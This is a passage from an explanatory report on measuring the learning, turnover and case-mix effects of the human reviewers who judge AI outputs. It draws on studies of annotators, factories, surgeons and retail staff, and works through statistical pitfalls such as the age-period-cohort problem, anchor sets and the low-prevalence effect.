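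Weiss also calculated how average output differed between groups with different tenure, without adjusting for who had left. Between the fifth and sixth months this average rose by 1.7%, more than the median worker's output rose at any of the plants. Weiss attributes part of the rise to departures, since the least able workers were the most likely to quit. Slow starters probably contributed too, since at one plant the quarter of workers with the lowest output in their first month raised their average by 5% over the same period. Bad luck in the first month can't explain a gain measured so much later, though departures within that group might.

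The plateau at six months may reflect workers' incentives rather than the limit of their ability. Once workers came close to the expected output for their job, the company paid them according to the output of their group, which averaged 125 people, so they had little to gain by working faster. Colleagues may also have pressured them not to.

How much a new reviewer has left to learn also depends on what they did before. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) surveyed managers about their workers' productivity to separate the effect of time in the current job from that of total experience. Previous experience was a poor substitute for time in the current job, and how well it substituted varied widely between jobs. A grader who arrives from another vendor may know how to compare chatbot answers but still have to learn this developer's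 rules.

### Speed and accuracy in annotation

Studies of annotators need to measure quality separately from speed, because a careless label may go unnoticed for years. For windshield installers, the number of windshields installed is a reasonable measure of performance, since customers soon come back if one is badly fitted.

The largest body of evidence comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017). They analysed almost nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. For each type of task, Hata and colleagues compared the start and end of each worker's time on it, including only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of that type.

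| Work | People | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individuals' scores changed by about three points on average, some up and some down. Speed changed much more. Checkers took 4.5 seconds per item at first and under 3.4 by the end, about 25% less, and the decline looked like a power law.

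Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of other workers. This is a decent stand-in for correctness, since the researchers' own verdicts matched the majority's in 98.2% of a sample of 1,000. But the work was easy, and a worker who starts at 97.9% has almost no room to improve. The comparison also hides very early learning, because many workers improved over their first few tasks and then levelled off, which barely shows in their averages over months.

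Because people changed so little, their early work predicted their later work well. Hata and colleagues took question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks and used each writer's accuracy on the first five tasks (about 70 questions) to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. These predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points when the overall average was used as the prediction for everyone.

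About 7% of the workers describing images gradually learned to save effort by writing stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. Other workers still marked these sentences as correct, so the accuracy score didn't reflect the decline in quality.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether people would do better work if a stricter standard required it. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a checking task in which each had to keep a rating of either 96% or 70%, based on their last 30 known-answer cases. Only some workers could see their rating. Average ratings were 94.2% and 95.2% in the two groups with the 96% requirement and 93.3% and 93.6% in the two with the 70% requirement, a difference that chance could easily explain.

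The high bar changed who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%. With the low bar, almost everyone kept working. So raising the bar on a real team could raise its average simply by driving people away.

Not all of the workers who left were weak. The high bar allowed only one mistake in 30, and a worker whose true accuracy is 96% will make two or more about a third of the time.

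These were simple tasks, and harder judgements may leave more room for learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to reviewing flagged conversations. Twenty-five people read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents.

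Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. This is a good design for a changing team to copy because the same people label the same cases twice. Any difference between the two rounds must come from the annotators, their instructions or their working conditions.

The annotators got faster, with the average time per dialogue falling from 6.56 minutes to 5.86. They also changed their minds a lot, keeping only about 65% of their original technique labels. Whether the new labels were better is harder to say, because the dialogues had no settled answers. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, barely moved:

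| | Agreement, first round | Agreement, second round | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

The overall rise was not statistically significant. But the average number of possible consequences of giving in to the influence that experts listed rose from 2.28 to 3.27, while the average for non-experts went from 2.45 to 2.51. People who already know a field may learn more from practising in it, though the experts may also have listed more because they had a better idea of what the researchers wanted.

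Markiewicz and colleagues also tried using the labels to teach AI models. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled dialogues as examples and compared its answers on new dialogues with the annotators' labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.521 with 30 examples from the first round and 0.536 with 30 from the second. With only three examples, the second round's advantage shrank to 0.001. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on the labels, improved from 0.268 to 0.275.

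The second-round labels therefore seem slightly more useful, but they may not be more correct. The labels used to test the models came from the same 25 people, who had attended a question-and-answer session after the first round. That session may have led them to read the definitions the same way, right or wrong, which would also raise the overlap. A comparison group that attended the session but skipped the two weeks of practice would have helped separate the effect of the session from that of the practice.

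The annotators themselves were more confident that they had learned. Their ratings of their own competence and their certainty about individual answers both rose, but they also reported a heavier workload and rated their performance on the task lower than before. Self-reports like these are a poor substitute for measuring whether reviewers have improved.

Reviewers can get faster while their work gets worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

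Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that agreement declined because the annotators' attention flagged, since two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. The later batches also coincided with deadlines and the end of term at the annotators' university. Rushing does not seem to have caused the decline. The annotators sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

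In these studies, experience most consistently makes reviewers faster, but speed is weak evidence of better judgement. For simple labels, most of the gain in accuracy probably comes within the first few tasks. For harder work such as judging manipulation, Markiewicz and colleagues' experts suggest that learning may continue for weeks, but there is little evidence for this.

### Changes within a session

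A reviewer's accuracy also varies over a single day for reasons that have little to do with skill. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked for such changes in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen workers were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the second 100 photographs than on the first 100. Nine of them had passed the attention checks meant to catch careless workers.

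Chance explains at most a few of these falls. If everyone's true accuracy had been 94.9% throughout, about one person in 2,571 would have dropped that far by chance, though less accurate people's scores vary more by chance. The later photographs weren't harder, since other workers stayed accurate on them. One person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs before their accuracy collapsed. Another person's accuracy fell to about 15% for a stretch near the middle and then recovered completely. People don't forget how to recognize a frog during a session, so these people had presumably become tired or distracted.

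Reviewers' accuracy can vary more with the time of day than it is likely to improve in a quarter. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If a vendor moved its known-answer cases from the end of a shift to the beginning, its reviewers could appear to improve a great deal without having learned anything.

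CIFAR-10H covers one session per person, so it can't show whether anyone acquired a lasting skill. A team with records from many sessions can check by comparing the same part of each session, such as a reviewer's first 50 cases in a January session and first 50 in a March session. Improvement within a session may just be warming up, but improvement that lasts through a few days off is more likely to be learning.

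### Tenure, date and start cohort

Following individuals and comparing the same part of each session does not isolate the effect of experience. A reviewer who has been on the team for one more quarter is also working one quarter later, when the cases, rules and software may have changed. Reviewers who started at different times may also differ, because hiring gets better or worse.

These three influences are hard to separate because a person's tenure is always the date minus their start date. Suppose each of them changes scores at a steady rate:

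score = constant + a × tenure + b × date + g × start date

Here a is how much a reviewer learns per quarter, b is how much everyone's score changes per quarter for other reasons, and g is how much better each start cohort is than the one before. Now add any number c to a, subtract c from b and add c to g. The predicted score changes by:

c × tenure − c × date + c × start date = c × (tenure − date + start date) = 0

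The bracket is zero because tenure equals date minus start date, so the new slopes fit the data exactly as well as the old ones for any value of c. Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, gives the same algebra for age, calendar period and year of birth.

For example, suppose a vendor hires a new cohort every quarter. Each cohort scores 78% in its first quarter and gains two points in every quarter after that. All of the following explanations predict exactly the same scores:

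| Explanation | Learning per quarter (a) | Other changes per quarter (b) | Each cohort compared with the last (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers learn and nothing else changes | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody learns, cases get easier and hiring gets worse | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Reviewers learn fast, cases get harder and hiring improves | +3 | −1 | +1 |

Following one person holds their start date fixed, but tenure and date rise together, so the person's gain of two points per quarter is a + b. Comparing people who are working in the same quarter but joined a quarter apart gives a − g. Comparing successive cohorts in their first quarter on the team gives b + g. This last figure is the first minus the second, so a manager has only two independent equations for three unknowns. Hiring a thousand more reviewers would make the estimates more precise but would not supply a third independent equation.

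Papay and Kraft describe the same difficulty in research on teachers. If a district cuts class sizes and every pupil's results improve, teachers who were there before and after the cut will seem to have improved with experience.

Changes in the learning curve's slope are easier to interpret than the slope itself. Suppose reviewers gain six points in their second month and two in their third, no matter when they joined. If cases were getting easier at a steady rate, that would add the same amount to both gains, so it cannot explain why the third-month gain is four points smaller. Okubo (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, for surveys that interview the same people repeatedly and whose earlier interviews can change later answers.

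Weiss's main finding is fairly secure. At one plant, workers who joined in 1977 and those who joined in 1979 both improved by more than 10% in their second month and hardly at all in their sixth. A steady trend in working conditions could not have produced that slowdown in both groups.

If reviewers' scores stay flat after six months, it's hard to tell whether they have stopped learning or are still learning while the cases get harder at the same rate. Hata and colleagues could largely rule out harder cases because they assigned images at random, but few oversight teams receive cases at random.

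Okubo shows that if new people join only every fourth period, the model fits equally well whether a pattern that repeats every four periods is attributed to tenure or to date. A vendor that hires once a year and measures quarterly could therefore mistake a seasonal change in its cases for a pattern in how reviewers learn. Hiring some people every quarter avoids this.

### Information that breaks the tie

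To estimate how much reviewers learn, the manager needs outside information about at least one of the three slopes.

Researchers often assume that people stop learning after a certain point. Papay and Kraft describe earlier research on teachers that assumed no improvement after ten years in the job. Under that assumption, any change in veterans' results comes from something else that changed over time, such as the difficulty of the cases, and researchers can subtract it from novices' gains. But if veteran reviewers are in fact improving by half a point per quarter, the manager will attribute that improvement to easier cases and underestimate every novice's learning by the same amount. If veterans get worse, as Safelite's installers did, the manager will overestimate novices' learning.

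Papay and Kraft used several methods with different assumptions to study more than 3,500 teachers in one US school district. Teachers improved fastest at the start of their careers, but under every method they continued to improve after their first five years. The common belief that teachers stop improving after about three years may come partly from methods that assumed a plateau.

Information about the start cohorts can also help. If every new reviewer takes the same entry test, the vendor can see whether recruits are getting better. Even a rough estimate helps. In the example above, if the manager is confident that successive cohorts differ by no more than half a point, reviewers must be learning between 1.5 and 2.5 points per quarter. The comparison has to include everyone who joined, since leaving out those who quit early would bring back the survivor effect. An entry test of general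 ability won't help if it misses what makes people good at the job.

An anchor set, whose cases keep the same content and difficulty, can show how much of the date effect comes from changes in the cases. Measuring the effects of changes in software or rules requires separate evidence. Sometimes a change affects only part of a team, as when half the reviewers get a new tool. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) explains that comparing groups with the same start date and tenure isolates the effect of such a change, but can't separate the effects of changes that affected everybody from differences between cohorts.

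Another approach is to study people whose experience does not increase with every calendar year, such as teachers who leave the profession and return years later, for instance after having children. The Shanker Institute's *Recent Evidence On Teacher Experience And Productivity* warns that these teachers may not be typical, and that the break may affect how they improve.

Oversight teams have a more convenient source of variation, because many reviewers work part-time. Suppose one reviewer judges 500 cases in a quarter and gains one point, while another judges 1,500 in the same quarter and gains three. If both learn the same amount from each case, the extra 1,000 cases were worth two points. At that rate, learning explains all of both gains, so nothing else affected their scores. But Shaw and Lazear found large differences in how fast individuals learn, and managers may give more work to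 the quick learners. Assigning the extra cases at random would prevent this.

Statistical software can hide the problem by producing a single answer without any outside information. Matsumoto tested three such methods on 13 artificial datasets with known slopes. Two methods recovered the true slopes in 4 datasets each, and the third did so in 10. When the methods failed, they had pushed the estimated differences between cohorts towards zero. A manager who relied on them would in effect be assuming that the vendor's hiring never got better or worse.

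A manager who only wants to know whether a training course works may not have to solve the problem. Okubo shows that steady learning cannot bias the estimate of the course's effect if the regression includes a separate baseline for each person and a separate effect for each date. Learning that slows down can still bias the estimate, because novices improve quickly whether or not they take the course. Adding a separate effect for each length of tenure corrects this bias, as long as reviewers with the same tenure don't all take the course at the same time.

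## What a team keeps when people leave

A reviewer who works out how to handle an awkward kind of case may leave the next month and take that knowledge with them. Some of it may stay with the team if the reviewer added an example to the guidelines or explained the problem to a colleague.

A team's skill can lie in its individual members, in their familiarity with one another, or in the guidelines, examples and routines that newcomers inherit. When a manager replaces some members, the effect on performance should depend on where the skill lies. The table shows the expected results if the team has been improving, every group of recruits is equally able and the cases stay the same.

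| Where the skill is | New cohort's first-week scores | Stayers' scores after colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members | Same as earlier cohorts' | Unchanged |
| Familiarity with one another | Same as earlier cohorts' | Fall, then recover |
| Guidelines, examples and routines | Higher than earlier cohorts' | Unchanged |

Dividing a team's improvement among stayers, joiners and leavers is less reliable if familiarity between teammates matters, because the formula assumes that nobody's score depends on who else is on the team. If four departures make the six remaining reviewers worse at their jobs, the formula attributes that loss to the stayers, although turnover caused it.

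The evidence on where organisations keep their skill comes mainly from shipyards, factories, hospitals, software companies and shops. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of an oversight team.

### Learning and forgetting in shipyards

Researchers who study factories often plot performance against the total number of units a factory has ever produced. The usual organisational learning curve is:

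hours per unit = A × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, A is the hours the first unit took, and b sets the speed of learning. This is the same power law as for individual reviewers, with the whole organisation's output in place of one person's practice.

Cumulative output can never fall, so the formula implies that a shipyard could close for two years, hire an entirely new workforce and carry on exactly where it stopped. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace Q with a stock of knowledge, K:

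Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Each month the organisation keeps a share λ of last month's stock of experience, K, and adds new experience, q, such as ships built or cases reviewed. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K equals Q, the total experience added so far.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, fitted a model of this kind to American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output greatly overstates how much of it lasts. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which quotes a summary by the researcher Hidalgo, puts their estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% a month. Small differences in the monthly rate matter a great deal over a year without production:

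| Lost per month | Left after a year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 6% | 48% |
| 3% | 69% |
| 0% | 100% |

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. Hidalgo, summarizing Thompson, gives the rate as 3% to 6% a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which fits only the top of that range.

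Thompson's data made it possible to control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel will slow down even if its workers remember everything about the old one, and without this control researchers would mistake the slowdown for forgetting. An oversight team that starts receiving a new kind of case could seem forgetful for the same reason.

Forgetting also limits how much experience a team can accumulate. If a team reviews the same number of cases every month, K levels off at q/(1 − λ). That is four months' worth of experience if the team loses 25% a month, and about 33 months' worth if it loses 3%. So a team that has stopped improving may still be learning, but only fast enough to replace what it loses.

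Teams lose knowledge when members get rusty and when experienced members leave, and the retained share doesn't distinguish between the two. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated them using records of ambulance companies and their staff, and found that turnover had about twice the effect of individual skill decay. They also argue that turnover does less damage when technology is changing, because the departing workers' experience was becoming obsolete anyway. An oversight team may therefore lose less than a departing member's tenure suggests if much of that member's knowledge is about how last year's chatbot failed.

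### A new shift at a car plant

A more direct test of where knowledge is held is to bring in a group of new workers and see how well they perform at first. In *Organizational Learning Curves*, Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) adapted the learning curve for this purpose by estimating how much knowledge passes between shifts in the same plant.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses detailed data from a major carmaker's assembly plant. The plant began making new models with one shift, whose defect rate fell quickly, and added a second shift some weeks later. The second shift started at roughly the defect rate the first had already reached. If the knowledge had been in the first workers' heads, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate and repeated the learning curve. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers did not hold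 most of the knowledge, even though much of the learning came through them.

This makes sense because the plant had systems for recording the faults workers noticed and improving the process, so later workers benefited from fixes to problems they had never seen. The equivalent on an oversight team would be a reviewer who reports an ambiguous rule and a manager who rewrites it before the next cohort arrives.

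The same comparison gives a rough measure of how much a team can pass on:

share passed on = (old cohort's first error rate − new cohort's first error rate) / (old cohort's first error rate − old cohort's current error rate)

Suppose the original reviewers' error rate has fallen from 30% to 20%. If equally able newcomers start at 22%, the share of the improvement available to them is 8/10, or 80%. If they start at 30%, the share is zero.

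A car plant can probably keep its improvements through staff turnover more easily than an oversight team can, because a better-fitting part helps whoever is on the line. A clearer guideline helps only reviewers who read it and can recognise the cases it covers.

### Surgeons and software teams

Work in hospitals seems harder to hand over. Some heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital within a short period, so researchers can compare the same surgeon's results in different places. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that fewer of a surgeon's patients died at a hospital when the surgeon had recently done more operations there. Extra operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

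If the skill had been entirely the surgeon's own, practice at one hospital should have improved the surgeon's results at every hospital. Huckman and Pisano have preliminary evidence that the surgeons were becoming familiar with a particular hospital's assets, which could include its staff as well as its equipment. Alternatively, hospitals may send more patients to surgeons who already do well there, in which case good results would be causing the high volume.

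*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 operations during the ten years after a new procedure appeared. Experience with that procedure improved results more than experience with related ones, but its benefit was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it. If reviewing is similar, the most relevant experience a new hire gained at another vendor may also be the kind that transfers least.

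The example of these surgeons suggests a limit to what a vendor can learn from the car plant. Even an expert may need to work in a place for a while before performing well there, and no first-day handbook will fully replace that time.

Part of what people learn on the job is how to work with each other. Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used US Medicare records for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors caring for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience was associated with a 10% to 13% fall in deaths within 30 days.

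*Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) found something similar at an Indian software company where employees regularly form new teams for projects. The study measured familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with every other member. Teams with more familiarity performed better, and so did teams whose members had spent longer in their current roles. Years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance, which is a good reason to record a reviewer's time on the team and in the role instead of time with the vendor.

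In *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, Huckman and Staats (2013) report on 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees at Wipro. A 50% increase in team familiarity went with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. Good performance may explain some of the familiarity, since managers have an obvious reason to reunite people who worked well together.

Turnover breaks up working relationships faster than it replaces people. The ten-person team has 45 possible pairs of colleagues. Replacing four members with strangers leaves only 15 of those pairs, so 40% turnover removes two-thirds of the working relationships.

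How much familiarity a team loses when people leave depends on whether its reviewers work together. Many annotators judge cases alone and never speak to another annotator, so they have little to lose. A team that settles disagreements in meetings, or passes medical questions to the member who used to be a nurse, has more to lose. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". Argote, Aven and Kush studied it in groups whose membership changed in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*.

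Some popular evidence that familiarity helps teams is weaker than it seems. Huckman and Staats cite research showing that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together. This could be close to what chance would produce if crews change so often that most flights are first-day flights. They also cite a more persuasive NASA study, in which tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who didn't. Familiarity may help only up to a point. In professional basketball, moderate familiarity reduced bad passes, but teams with too much of it made more errors, perhaps because opponents could predict their moves.

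### When turnover does the most damage

Zubanov, in *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, counts more than 150 published studies of turnover, with mixed findings. Zubanov found that turnover brought some benefits at one of two retail firms and none at the other, and that its costs outweighed any benefits at both.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that some workplaces depend more on what individual workers know. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied 48 months of turnover at the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the company's standard procedures, and there was no measurable harm where managers insisted on them.

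This is consistent with the idea that procedures can stand in for experienced staff. However, the study did not assign managers to stores at random, and a manager who enforces procedures may also be better at training people. An oversight team's guidelines can also pass on mistakes as well as knowledge. If a rule gives the wrong answer on some cases, a team that follows it closely will keep making the same errors however often its members change.

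Experiments can avoid the problem of differences between managers, but their results can still be hard to interpret. In *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2020) worked with a retail chain whose chief executive asked the managers of randomly chosen stores to do what they could to reduce quitting. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter, but sales did not rise. This doesn't prove that turnover was harmless, because the managers also spent less time on customer service, which could have cancelled out the benefit of keeping staff.

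Laboratory studies can control turnover more tightly. In *Group Learning Curves*, Argote, Insko, Yovetich and Romero (1995) had small groups make folded-paper products over six periods and replaced a member between periods in some of the groups. All the groups improved with practice, but those with stable membership improved more. Turnover did less harm when the task was complex than when it was simple. The researchers suggested that groups doing complex work kept finding new methods, so a departing member took away knowledge that was already going out of date.

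Turnover among people doing simple labelling should not be vendors' greatest worry, because a departure can only remove skill that the person had acquired. Hata and colleagues' online workers gained very little accuracy after their first few tasks, while the folded-paper groups were still improving in later periods and so had more to lose.

The timing of departures and the jobs of the people leaving matter too, as *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* argues. Losing four reviewers in one week, rather than one a month, may leave nobody free to train their replacements. A team may also struggle more after losing its only chemist than after losing several generalists.

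### Comparing new cohorts in their first week

A vendor can repeat the car-plant test every time it hires. In their first week, new reviewers have had little time to learn from their own cases or get to know their colleagues. Leaving out luck and severity, their scores depend mainly on:

first-week score = entry ability + what the team passes on + tool help − case difficulty

If two cohorts of new members have the same entry ability, tools and cases, any difference between their average first-week scores comes from what the team passes on. A higher average for the later cohort means that the team has learned something it can keep after the people who learned it leave.

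Everyone in this comparison has the same tenure, so individual learning does not affect the result. An anchor set can account for changes in the cases, and a common entry test can account for differences in ability.

Suppose the January cohort averages 70% on the entry test and 74% in its first week, and the July cohort averages 74% and 80%. The July recruits did six points better in their first week, but they were also stronger applicants. If each extra point on the entry test tends to go with an extra half point in the first week among people in the same cohort, the four-point difference in entry scores accounts for two of the six points. The other four may come from better guidelines or training.

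That adjustment is probably too small, because luck in the entry scores weakens their measured relationship with later scores. If 70% of the variation in entry scores reflects real ability, the true slope is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Better recruits then account for 2.9 points, leaving 3.1.

This comparison needs more than a few joiners. Suppose reviewers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and each reviewer judges 100 known-answer cases. Their observed scores will then have a standard deviation of about six points. With four people in each cohort, the standard error of the difference between two cohorts is more than four points, as large as the effect in the example. With 20 in each, it is 1.9 points, just small enough to distinguish a four-point difference from zero. A small team could combine joiners from several quarters.

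The average should include people who quit early. The manager has to keep the entry test secret, since candidates who have seen the questions will look more capable than they are. The examples in the training material must not closely resemble the known-answer cases, or newcomers will score higher in their first week without being better prepared for the rest of the job.

This comparison could change how the manager explains the ten-person team's results. The team's four joiners averaged 85.5% in their first quarter, above the stayers' 83%. Good recruitment may explain this, but if the leavers had helped write a much better training course before they went, their work might also have raised the joiners' scores. Comparing joiners with stayers in the same quarter doesn't remove the course's effect, because the stayers never took it. To find out whether the course helped, the manager would need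 the joiners' entry scores and the first-week results of earlier cohorts.

First-week scores can also leave out part of what a team passes on. Good feedback from colleagues may have little effect in the first five days but help newcomers improve faster over the next two months. A manager can check for this by comparing how much each cohort improves between its first and eighth weeks, using the same anchor cases each time and counting only people who were present in both weeks.

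## When the cases change

A team's score also depends on how hard its cases are, and teams rarely get the same kind of work for long. A new model may make subtler mistakes. A new policy may require reviewers to judge medical advice for the first time. A harm that reviewers saw every day may almost disappear after the developer fixes its cause. Any of these changes can raise or lower a team's accuracy even if no reviewer's skill changes.

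### How software changes the work

Software often determines which cases people see. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) reports that social media reviewers get cases from automatic enforcement systems and users' reports, and that companies group near-duplicates to save time. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 posts, of which 40 are copies of one obvious scam. The reviewer judges all 40 copies and 45 of the other 60 posts correctly, for a score of 85%. If the company starts grouping duplicates, the 40 copies become a single case, and the same judgments score 46 out of 61, or about 75%.

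Even a change in the format of the posts can affect agreement rates. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers asked annotators to check posts that the social network Bluesky had flagged as harmful. The annotators agreed with the flag on 90.9% of posts that started a conversation but on only 71.5% of replies, and they often noted that they needed more context. If replies rose from 20% to 60% of the flagged posts, overall agreement would fall from 87% to 79%, even if no one judged differently.

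Bluesky had flagged only about 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. A test set built entirely from flagged cases will therefore leave out much of what the filters miss. If the filters improve, reviewers may start receiving kinds of harm they have never been tested on.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

When a manager knows which category each case belongs to, the simplest remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each category and then average the results using the same case mix in both periods:

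adjusted score = Σ (category's share of the fixed mix) × (accuracy on that category)

The six stayers on the ten-person team scored 82% in the first quarter. Their 83% in the second quarter included help from new software, and with the software switched off they score only 80% on that quarter's cases. Suppose there are two categories, routine and ambiguous:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
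| Routine cases, share of total | 80% | 70% |
| Ambiguous cases, share of total | 20% | 30% |
| Accuracy on routine cases | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy on ambiguous cases | 58% | 59% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 82% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the first quarter's mix | 82% | 83% |

The stayers became more accurate on both kinds of case, but their overall accuracy fell because they received a larger share of difficult cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Reweighting the stayers' later results to match the first quarter's mix of cases turns the two-point loss into a one-point gain.

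The choice of mix affects the measured gain when reviewers improve more in one category than another. If the stayers had improved by 5 points on ambiguous cases and not at all on routine ones, their overall gain would be 1 point with the first quarter's mix and 1.5 with the second's. A manager should choose the mix before seeing the results and keep it.

Someone other than the reviewers should sort the cases, because reviewers may be inclined to call a case ambiguous after getting it wrong. Small categories also make the adjusted score less certain. If the six stayers had judged only 30 ambiguous cases in total, the standard error of their accuracy on those cases would be about nine points. That would add 1.8 points of uncertainty to the adjusted score, even though the category's weight is only 20%.

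Reweighting can't handle a category that a new policy has created, because it has no earlier score to compare against. The manager has to leave that category out of the comparison and report it separately. Reweighting also doesn't correct for cases that get harder within a category, for example because a new model's routine mistakes are less obvious.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set solves that problem by keeping the content and difficulty of the cases constant. The manager could build one by sampling cases at random from each category and from many days of the first quarter's traffic. The set needs acceptable cases as well as bad ones so that the manager can measure false alarms. For graders who choose between two answers, each anchor case would be a saved pair of answers from fixed versions of the models.

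Several experts then judge each case independently under the written policy and discuss any disagreements. If they keep only the cases they agreed on from the start, the set will be easier than the real job. The manager randomly divides the finished set into batches and mixes one batch, unmarked, into ordinary work each quarter.

Reusing the same cases would hold their difficulty constant, but reviewers might remember them. Repetition can also change how people judge a case. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* describes experiments in which moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Repeating headlines could therefore make a team look worse at spotting false ones and better at recognising true ones.

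Fresh cases from the same categories avoid this, but one batch may be harder than another by chance. Suppose the share of reviewers who get a case right varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. If all six stayers judge the same 100 cases in one quarter and a different 100 in the next, the standard error of the change in their average is about 3.4 points. Giving each stayer a different random 100 reduces it to 2.2, because the team then covers 600 cases a quarter. A manager with only two batches can give half the reviewers batch A first and the other half batch B, then swap, so that any difference in difficulty between the batches cancels out.

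Reviewers may also share answers, especially if software shows them the correct answer after each anchor case. To check for leaks, the manager can hold back some cases and later compare scores on them with scores on older cases from the same categories. If reviewers do much better on the older cases, the answers have probably leaked.

Correct answers can also go out of date. If a policy change reverses the right answer on 5% of the anchor cases and nobody updates the key, reviewers who apply the new policy with 84% accuracy will score only 80.6%, so they will seem to have got worse by more than three points. Dropping the affected cases from both quarters and recalculating the earlier score is safer than only correcting the key, because a case may be easier or harder to judge under the new rule.

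In the second quarter, the six stayers score 84% without software on anchor cases as hard as the first quarter's. The changes in their unassisted scores are then:

learning = 84 − 82 = +2 points

harder cases = 80 − 84 = −4 points

Reweighting by category accounted for three of the four points lost to harder cases. The fourth was lost because cases also got harder within their categories. The two-point gain can be called "learning" only if the members who stayed are applying the same standards as before.

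Both estimates have standard errors of about 2.2 points, as did the stayers' original one-point gain, so chance could explain the two-point gain and possibly the loss too. Each stayer would need to judge about 470 anchor cases a quarter to reduce the standard error of the gain to one point. A manager might do better to combine several quarters.

### When bad cases become rare

An anchor set keeps the test cases constant, but a reviewer's response to a case can depend on what else is in the queue. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

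People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because their decision threshold changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where the target was present about half the time with searches where it was present no more than 30% of the time. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their discrimination (d′) didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

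Suppose a team can tell bad cases from acceptable ones with a d′ of 1.68. The developer fixes a fault in the model, so bad cases fall from half of the team's work to 5%, and the reviewers' threshold, c, rises from 0 to 0.5:

| | Half of cases are bad | 5% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 63% |
| False alarms | 20% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |

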